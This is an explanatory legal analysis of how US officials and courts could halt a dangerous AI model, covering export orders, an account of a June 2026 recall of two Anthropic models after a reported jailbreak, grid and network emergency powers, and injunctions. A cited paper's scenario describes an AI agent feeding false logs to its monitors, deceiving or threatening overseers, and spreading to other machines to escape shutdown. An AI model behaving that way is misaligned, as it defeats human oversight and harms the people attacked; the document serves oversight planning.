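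The other reply is that breaking into a computer network is not an exchange of information in any ordinary sense. Even the TikTok judge accepted that the Act permits restrictions that affect information only tangentially. An order blocking a model's ability to carry out attacks would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that took a popular chatbot offline. But officials in the test case want to stop the whole model.

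### What the tariff ruling changed

In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not give the president power to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" importation, but the majority said that regulating something ordinarily means controlling it or setting rules for it, and does not include taxing it. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) called the holding narrow but significant.

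The ruling barely weakens the case for a shutdown order, because such an order would raise no revenue. Officials would also not need to rely on the word "regulate", since the Act separately allows the president to "prohibit" the "use" of property. Justice Kagan combined the Act's nine verbs with the 11 kinds of dealing they apply to and counted 99 permitted actions, including prohibiting use.

The ruling may be a bigger obstacle when the target is American. The majority described the Act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. A developer with customers in Europe is engaged in foreign commerce, but its lawyers would argue that serving American customers from its own machines in Texas is not foreign commerce.

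Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the clear-permission rule from *West Virginia v. EPA*. They refused to exempt emergency laws from the rule, and they found it significant that no president had used the Act for tariffs in almost 50 years. A developer could make the same argument about closing an American company's data center, although that part of the opinion did not command a majority.

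The tariffs also lasted much longer in court than the app bans did. Lower courts ruled against them in May 2025 but paused their decisions, and the tariffs stayed in place until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If judges treated a shutdown order the same way, it could stay in force for nearly nine months after the developer first won.

### Renewal and termination

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from running indefinitely. A declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a notice, and presidents routinely issue one. They renewed the emergency over Zimbabwe every year from 2004 to 2022. The first emergency under the sanctions law, which President Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force.

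Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The law originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but Congress had to change it after the Supreme Court struck down that kind of procedure in 1983. In April 2023, President Biden signed a joint resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency.

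A developer would do better to sue or to ask the Treasury to lift the freeze. If it sued, it might have to argue without seeing all the evidence, because the Act lets the government show classified material to the judge alone.

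## What did the June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models show?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. The order shows that the US government can get a leading AI model taken offline within hours when the developer obeys. It shows much less about what would happen if a developer refused, because Commerce used an export control and never ordered anyone to shut down a machine.

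### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests, especially about hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. The main dates and times come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

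| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed the safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and demand that it withdraw both models within 90 minutes |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Commerce's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
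| 26 June | Commerce frees Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 90-minute deadline came in the phone call, before there was any legal order. A source at the company told Axios that the caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running, and Anthropic took them down only after it received a binding letter. The government took about four and a half hours from the phone call to produce the order, and the company took about as long to carry it out. The combined time would fit easily within the test case's 24 hours.

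Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required a licence for any export of the models "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The models came back in stages. Lutnick wrote in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had made significant progress with the government and now had appropriate safeguards. He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with computing capacity for testing them.

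### Why the government acted

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how those users might use the models. The immediate cause seems to have been Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company had refused.

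Relations between the White House and Anthropic were poor before the order. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that customer, a telecom firm, without any such threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports both accounts.

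Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. It said it had seen no evidence of harm, and that recalling models by this standard would stop every leading developer from releasing anything new. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

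The company that ran these tests has a stake in the outcome, but the tests are specific and the government has published nothing to rebut them. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said another part of Commerce assesses models. The public still can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

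### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. BIS administers it and can use an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

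Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Nvidia received letters about its sales to China in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it applied to every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

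The government did not publish the directive or explain its legal basis, but the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two provisions. In October, Perez still described the legal basis as unstated, which was true only of what the government had released.

The first provision lets Commerce place "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The U.S. Code mentions informing a person that a licence is required, so the form of the letter was sound. But Commerce may control only technologies that an interagency process has identified, and that process must include a public comment period. In 2018, Commerce asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI. A developer would argue that listing a broad category as a candidate does not identify a particular model.

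The same provision bars Commerce from controlling anything covered by the information exemption in sanctions law, which helped defeat the TikTok bans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes that exemption as a limit that the export rules lack, which is true of the rules in general but not of interim controls. The dispute over whether a chatbot's answers count as information would therefore arise for interim controls too.

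The second provision is a BIS rule that lets the agency issue an individual notice when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A model that finds software flaws could plausibly be useful to them. But a worldwide ban is harder to justify on that basis, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its scope unprecedented.

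### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, exports include shipments out of the United States and releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which are called "deemed exports". For example, giving a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in California counts as exporting it to Canada.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that model weights fit this rule best. Commerce could probably stop Anthropic from giving the weights to its foreign employees or sending them to a server abroad. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, so a control on the weights alone would have left the public service running.

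To stop the service, Commerce had to treat access to the model as an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that Commerce did not already have the power to regulate it.

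The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that some answers, such as working instructions for an attack, are themselves controlled technology. That would support a ban on those answers, but the letter covered both models in full. It could also argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. The rule expressly excludes that version from deemed exports, even though such reconstruction is possible. Overall, Commerce's power over the weights looks solid, but it is doubtful whether Commerce can also restrict access to the models.

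### What a court could review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. So a developer can't ask a judge to overturn a letter merely because Commerce weighed the evidence badly or ignored a milder alternative. The argument about milder alternatives helped TikTok, but its case involved a different statute.

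A developer could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument is strong here, given the doubts about access. The constitutional argument might include a claim of retaliation, which a judge had found likely in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

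The first reported challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. The models had been offline for 11 days by then. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so an injunction would have had little left to stop.

### What the order left running

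No data center closed, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order did not mention training or forbid Americans to use Fable 5. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check every user's nationality in real time. Developers now have a good reason to build such a check, so an identical order might interrupt much less service next time.

Anthropic also cooperated, although it called the order a misunderstanding. It obeyed within hours and sent engineers to meet officials the following Monday. The developer in the test case would refuse. Its executives would risk up to 20 years in prison for willfully breaking export law, the same maximum as under sanctions law, but the threat of prosecution would not by itself shut down the servers.

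Officials could send a second letter to the cloud provider in Virginia. On Commerce's reading of the law, the provider would have to block foreign users, and it might cut off the model altogether to be safe. In Texas the developer could remove its foreign users and staff and keep the model running for Americans. Export law would give officials little basis for stopping it, even if the model was dangerous, unless they could show that it was sending controlled technology abroad.

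### Executive Order 14409 and OpenAI's delay

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, ten days before the letter. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. It also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

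The executive order does not let anyone halt a model. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or advance approval for developing new models. That wording does not cancel Commerce's powers under other laws, so the executive order neither supported nor prevented the letter to Anthropic.

OpenAI delayed the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without a legal order. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The general release followed in July. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024 and notes that OpenAI complied under protest.

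The company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and officials have encouraged other developers to take this as a warning. When a congressman asked Kessler at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. One person familiar with the letter called the result a de facto licensing regime. Such pressure can delay a release, but only if the company wants to stay on good terms with Washington. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to address shutdowns directly.

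### Chips already abroad

Export law can also reach an AI system through its chips. US rules still apply to American chips after they leave the country, and to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Since late 2023, companies have generally needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the chips or a right to inspect them.

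Commerce can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice. That stops undelivered chips, but it doesn't generally require owners to turn off chips they already have. Officials have a stronger case if the operator has broken a licence condition, because the rules forbid anyone to use or service an item knowing it is involved in a violation. In May 2025 Commerce warned companies that using certain Huawei AI chips could break this rule. BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy* lists separate limits on Americans who support certain weapons and military intelligence programs abroad.

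A denial order goes further by cutting a company off from American technology and forbidding others to service what it already has. If Commerce finds that a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order without a hearing, lasting up to 180 days. In April 2018 it imposed a denial order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. About three and a half weeks later, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main business.

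ZTE needed a constant supply of American parts to make new products, whereas a finished data center can run for a long time on the equipment it already has. Russian airlines were still flying Boeing aircraft three years after Commerce barred companies from servicing them in 2022. AI chips fail, but at a low rate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 of them, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost less than a tenth of them in a year.

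A ban on servicing the Abu Dhabi site would therefore take months or years to stop the model. A threat to withhold future chips might work the same day if the operator valued those chips more than the developer's business. Otherwise, Washington would need the Emirati government to order the halt under Emirati law.

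## Can US officials lawfully cut a data center's electricity or network?

US officials have no quick and clearly lawful way to cut off a data center's electricity because an AI model inside it is dangerous. The federal laws on electricity emergencies are meant to keep power flowing, and they apply to shortages and attacks on the grid. The president can also close communications networks, but must proclaim a war or threat of war before closing fibre-optic cables. Even a lawful power cut might not stop the model, because many data centers can generate their own electricity.

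### The last of six steps

Colgan and colleagues concluded in a paper published by Brown University in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough if it escaped its operators' control tomorrow. They treat a power cut as the last of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
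| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its logins | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
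| 5. Force others to disconnect its network | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation operators | Officials must reach many companies without missing one, using untested or unsuitable laws |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Officials would need the last step only if the others failed. The developer might refuse to act, as in the test case, or be unable to. The system might have turned the developer's accounts and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree soon enough that the system was out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all these failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

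Their scenario is deliberately modest, since officials might ignore the law in a civilizational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't step in because its license gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

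The paper lists five ways a power cut could fail, including trouble finding the hardware, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. A power cut is also unlikely to work if the agent can move to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

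Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the more realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily. They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. DW reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would have the AI company disable its own systems.

### Emergency orders to the grid

The main federal emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. The energy secretary may use it during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, equipment, or fuel or water for power plants, or by "other causes". The secretary can order temporary connections and whatever generation, delivery, exchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency. The order needs no hearing or advance notice.

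The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. But the statute lets the secretary require generation and delivery, and does not mention stopping either. Officials could argue that the power to decide where electricity goes includes the power to withhold it from some customers, as utilities do in a rolling blackout. They would have little precedent to cite. The orders issued from 2000 to 2024 either kept generators running or connected the main Texas grid to neighboring grids, and the Congressional Research Service found no published order that tested whether the secretary can make even a generator cut its output.

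The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* makes it much harder to argue that "other causes" could include a dangerous AI model. The case concerned an aging coal plant that was due to close in 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay open, although Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had both approved the closure.

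The court canceled the order, holding that section 202(c) covers only risks to grid reliability that require an immediate response from the Energy Department in particular. It wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

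Under that test, a model that attacks power plants probably creates an emergency for the grid, but one that steals money or attacks hospitals does not. A model that makes a huge data center's electricity use swing sharply might also create one, whether or not the harm is intended.

The ruling came almost 16 months after the order, which Wright had renewed several times. Anyone who objects to such an order must normally ask the department to reconsider before going to court, and the order stays in force in the meantime. An energy secretary willing to stretch the statute could therefore cut a data center's grid supply quickly but unlawfully, and lose in court only much later.

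An order has no fixed time limit unless it conflicts with environmental law, in which case it lasts up to 90 days and the secretary can renew it. Disobeying it can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, before adjustment for inflation. Companies that comply are protected from environmental claims, but they don't get the general protection from lawsuits that the Defense Production Act provides. A utility might therefore worry more about being sued by the developer than a cloud provider following an order under that Act would.

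The department has kept issuing emergency orders since the ruling. In November 2026 it allowed an old generating unit in Maryland to keep running until the end of the year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026). The grid operator had asked for that order, but the operator in Michigan apparently had not asked for the one there.

### Orders to use backup power

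In 2026 the Energy Department began using section 202(c) on data centers themselves. On 22 January, Wright wrote to grid operators offering emergency orders to bring customers' backup generators into use when the grid ran short of power. Seven grid operators obtained such orders that winter, and the department issued seven more over the summer.

The Department of Energy usually acted within a day, according to the dates in its notices, such as *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) on the Texas order. ERCOT runs the main Texas grid, and PJM runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia.

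| Grid operator | Applied | Order issued | Order expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 24 January | 24 January | 27 January |
| PJM | 26 January | 26 January | 31 January |
| PJM | 17 May | 18 May | 20 May |
| PJM | 27 June | 30 June | 3 July |
| PJM | 11 October | 12 October | 16 October |

The Department of Energy's May order, *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), let PJM direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run. PJM could do this only as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of grid alert, when operators start cutting off customers. The order also bound the generators' owners, so the department claimed authority over equipment on a customer's property. It exempted generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, military sites and water treatment plants.

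The October order, described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), gave PJM the same last-resort authority for four days. Many power plants and transmission lines were due to be offline for autumn maintenance, and the department expected high demand. Shortly before the order, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much grid operators had used backup generators.

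These orders do almost the opposite of what officials would want in an AI emergency. PJM asked for the May order so that data centers would run on their own generators, leaving more electricity for homes. An operator could have complied fully by switching to its generators while keeping every model running.

Officials could try ordering the utility to disconnect the building. But that order would cover only the power the utility delivers, so the data center operator could lawfully start its backup generators. To stop the computers, officials would need a second order forbidding the generators to run, whereas every order on backup generators so far has aimed to get them running.

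A more inventive approach would be to order the site's generators to send their electricity to the grid, leaving none for the computers. This is closer to the statute's wording, because the order would require generation and delivery. The order would still need a genuine shortage to justify it, and many backup generators cannot send power outside the building.

A sudden cut can also harm other customers. 404 Media reported that when one data center disconnected from PJM, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. An energy secretary who ordered a very large campus to disconnect at once could therefore cause the kind of disturbance that section 202(c) is supposed to prevent. Lowering the campus's demand gradually would be safer but slower.

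### Attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with a "grid security emergency". Such an emergency can arise from a physical attack, or from a malicious electronic act, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm that disrupts the devices or networks the grid relies on. The event must also significantly harm the reliability of important parts of the grid, but officials can act as soon as the danger is imminent.

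The president must first identify the emergency in writing. The energy secretary can then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect the grid or restore its reliability, with or without notice or a hearing. An order lasts up to 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but the president must make a new written finding each time.

Section 215A suits a shutdown better than section 202(c) because it doesn't limit the secretary to directing how electricity flows. It also covers users of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners and operators. A large data center connected to the high-voltage grid is arguably a user, so the secretary might be able to order the operator to turn off its computers, including those running on backup power. No president appears to have used the power, so courts have not settled what it allows.

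The trigger is much narrower, however. In the test case, the model would have to be attacking the grid or about to do so. The developer might argue that an act is "malicious" only if a person intended harm, and that nobody told the model to attack anything. Officials could answer that the definition does not specify who must commit the act. A court would probably be reluctant to leave the grid exposed while it settled the point, but no one has tested the argument in court.

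An order under Section 215A must also serve the grid's safety. If utilities blocked the model from their own systems, the secretary would have difficulty justifying keeping the data center closed on the grounds that the model was still attacking banks.

### State rules and Texas Senate Bill 6

Utilities can physically disconnect almost any customer, but state law generally requires them to serve anyone who wants electricity and pays for it. Virginia, for example, requires utilities to provide reasonably adequate service to anyone along their lines who asks for it. A utility that cut off a data center only because a federal official informally asked it to would risk violating that duty.

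State rules allow utilities to disconnect customers for certain reasons, such as unpaid bills, usually after a warning. Texas also lets a utility disconnect a customer without notice where there is a known dangerous condition, for as long as the condition lasts. This rule seems to be about hazards in the electrical service, because the other grounds for disconnecting without notice include unauthorized connections and meter tampering. The wording could be read more broadly to cover a dangerous AI model, but few utilities would want to be the first to test that reading.

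Grid operators can move much faster when the grid is about to fail. National reliability standards require them to have plans for cutting off customers, and they can carry out those plans without a new government order. But they may not use them to punish a customer or stop a computer program that poses no threat to the grid.

Texas has gone further than most states in planning for data centers. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires equipment that lets utilities cut off large loads, generally those of 75 megawatts or more, during an emergency. Some press reports therefore called it a "kill switch" law. The requirement applies only to loads that connect after 31 December 2025, so some of the state's biggest campuses may not be covered.

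The law also lets ERCOT act before it has to impose blackouts. After reasonable notice, it can have utilities require large customers to either start their backup generators or reduce their demand. A data center with enough generators could start them and keep computing.

Senate Bill 6 therefore solves part of the physical problem that Colgan and colleagues describe, because it puts a working switch between the grid and the data center. But ERCOT can use that switch only to protect the electricity supply, and neither the governor nor a federal official can use the law to target a data center for what its computers are doing, even if they are running a dangerous model.

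### Closing the network

Cutting a data center's network would leave the model running, but it could no longer send commands, attack other computers or answer customers. In many emergencies that would be nearly as good as turning it off.

The president's power to cut a data center's network comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606), which has separate rules for radio and wire communications.

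| | Radio stations | Wire facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation required | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | War or a threat of war involving the United States |
| Further finding by the president | The action is necessary for national security or defense | The action is necessary for national security and defense |
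| What the president may do | Close stations, remove their equipment or let the government use them | The same |
| Time limit | None stated | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides |

The Act's rules for wires almost certainly cover a data center's fibre-optic links, and probably the routers that direct its traffic. The Act defines wire communication as sending signals by wire, cable or a similar connection, and includes the equipment and services that go with it.

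It is less clear whether the servers running the model are wire communication facilities. The definition mentions the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications, and a server that answers customers receives and sends messages. But by that reasoning, every laptop and office computer on the internet would also be a wire communication facility. The president could avoid this argument by closing only the fibre links.

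The proclamation is a bigger obstacle. A model that disobeys its developer doesn't amount to a threat of war. The president would have a better case if a foreign government controlled the model, or if the model had attacked another country's armed forces and that country was threatening to retaliate. Judges seldom second-guess a president about whether war is likely, but they could still ask whether the statute covers a danger from software rather than from another country.

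The radio rules are easier to use because they apply in any national emergency. If the Texas campus had a backup satellite link, the president could close it after proclaiming a national emergency, but the fibre cables carrying nearly all the campus's traffic would stay open. Closing the satellite link would matter only if officials could also close the cables.

Section 706 has been law through several wars, but no president has used it to shut down part of the internet. In December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt used its power over radio to let a government board close private stations. Congress added the power over wires the following month.

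In 2010, supporters of a Senate cybersecurity bill argued that section 706 already gave the president sweeping power over communications networks, and that their bill would limit it more precisely. Opponents said the bill itself would create an internet kill switch. In 2020, members of both parties introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which would have removed much of the president's power under section 706. Neither bill passed.

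An order would also have to reach every network company serving the site. Large data centers usually have cables from several carriers, and Colgan and colleagues warn that one missed connection could defeat the effort. The penalties for disobeying are small by industry standards. A person faces up to $1,000 and a year in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. The penalties are higher if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

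Officials could instead ask the carriers to disconnect the site voluntarily. Carriers' contracts commonly let them suspend a customer whose traffic is harming other networks. That may be enough when a model is visibly breaking into computers, but a carrier would be less willing to act if the developer denied that anything was wrong.

### The Virginia and Texas sites

The developer in Virginia rents servers from a cloud provider on PJM's grid. The Energy Department's record in 2026 suggests it could issue an order within the test case's 24 hours, but the order would be lawful only if the model endangered the grid. Even then, the servers would probably keep running on backup generators after the building was disconnected.

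Stopping the generators too, or closing the building's fibre links, would take every other customer offline. The provider can probably close the developer's account without affecting the others, so officials would do better to persuade the provider to act, or to use a law that binds it directly.

The Texas campus has its own gas generators, so a power cut might not stop the model. No cloud provider can intervene there, which is why a cut might otherwise be most useful in Texas. If the generators produced less electricity than the campus normally uses, the developer could turn off other work and give the model the remaining power.

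Officials would then have to cut off the gas supply. The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 lets the president allocate gas during a severe shortage that threatens homes, hospitals and other high-priority users. A dangerous model does not create a gas shortage, so this law has the same weakness as the laws on electricity.

These laws would give officials a sound basis for isolating the Texas campus only if the model was threatening the grid or the president could credibly proclaim a threat of war. Otherwise, officials would probably have to ask a federal court for an injunction against the developer, and perhaps against its gas supplier.

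## What can US courts and state governments do to order a shutdown or undo one?

A federal judge can order a company to stop running an AI model the same day the government asks, without hearing from the company first. But the government needs a law that entitles it to sue. A company that defied the order could also keep its machines running until someone else stopped them. A governor can act without a judge, and in some states can take over a data center during an emergency. Courts can also undo a shutdown, though rarely on its first day, and the owner may never recover its losses.

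### How quickly a judge can act

In federal court, Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure provides two urgent orders.

| | Temporary restraining order without notice | Preliminary injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing for the other side first | No | Yes |
| Special requirements | Sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable injury before the other side could be heard, and a lawyer's written reasons for not giving notice | Notice to the other side |
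| Duration | Up to 14 days, which the judge can extend by up to 14 more | Usually until the case ends |
| How to fight it | Ask the judge to lift it, on two days' notice or less | Appeal at once |

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for an injunction in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judges apply much the same test to restraining orders. Private plaintiffs usually have to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government does not.

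Judges have sometimes acted within hours. On 15 June 1971 the government sued to stop the *New York Times* from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and a judge in New York granted a restraining order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on free speech grounds 15 days later. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a shutdown order, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

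Gathering evidence would probably take longer than the hearing. In the test case, the developer holds most of the logs and disputes the government's account, so officials would have to give sworn statements based on what they had learned from victims, the cloud provider or their own investigators.

An injunction binds the parties, their staff and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps them break it. A cloud provider that knowingly kept running a forbidden model might fall into the last group. Officials would do better to name the provider as a defendant, to avoid a dispute over whether renting out servers counts as help.

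### When the developer ignores the judge

Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. A judge can impose daily fines large enough to hurt the company, or jail executives until they comply. Even if the company thinks the order is unlawful, it generally has to obey while challenging it.

Contempt penalties can still take weeks to force compliance. On 18 November 1946 a federal judge ordered the United Mine Workers not to hold a national coal strike, but the miners walked out anyway. In early December the judge fined the union $3.5 million and its leader, John L. Lewis, $10,000. Lewis called off the strike on 7 December, 19 days after the first order. The Supreme Court later cut the union's fine to $700,000 but required it to pay another $2.8 million if it disobeyed again.

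Rule 70 also allows a court to appoint someone to do what a party refuses to do, at that party's expense. At the Texas campus, the court could send in engineers protected by US marshals. But Rule 70 applies only to judgments and orders that a party can appeal, which normally excludes temporary restraining orders. The government would therefore probably have to go through a hearing and get a preliminary injunction first.

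### What the government could sue over

Rule 65 sets out how judges issue an injunction but doesn't give anyone a right to sue. According to Perez, state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures from companies but do not give officials power to interrupt a running system.

One federal option is 18 U.S.C. 1345, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop fraud that is under way or about to happen. In April 2011 the Justice Department used it, together with a wiretapping law, against Coreflood, a malicious program that stole banking passwords. A judge in Connecticut issued a restraining order without hearing from the program's unknown operators. The order let the government replace their control servers with its own and send infected computers a command to stop the program. This is probably the closest US precedent for a court-ordered software halt, but nobody came to court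 to defend Coreflood.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, also lets victims, including government bodies, seek an injunction. Intent would be difficult to prove, because the law mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access or damage a computer, and a developer would say that it never told its model to break in anywhere. That defense would get weaker the longer the developer kept the model running after learning what it was doing.

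The government might also sue without relying on a statute. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike because the strike obstructed the mail and interstate commerce. That reasoning would apply fairly well to a model that disabled payment networks across the country, but the case is old to rely on in an emergency.

States have a broader tool in public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, such as health and safety. A state attorney general could ask for a restraining order on this ground within a day, but resolving the full case can take years. Santa Clara County sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000, other California governments joined the suit, and the case settled only in 2019.

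None of these grounds covers a model that has only disobeyed its developer. Officials would need evidence that it had broken into something or was about to cause real harm.

### Seizing the servers

A search warrant doesn't require the developer's cooperation, because federal agents carry it out themselves. A magistrate judge can issue one by telephone, without telling the owner, if there is probable cause to believe that the property is evidence of a crime or that someone used it to commit one. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, judges can also order other companies to give reasonable help in carrying out a warrant.

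In April 2009 the FBI raided Core IP Networks, a data center company in Dallas, during a fraud investigation. Agents took equipment belonging to customers who were not suspects, and the company's chief executive said that about 50 businesses lost access to their data. A federal judge denied one of those businesses a restraining order to get its servers back.

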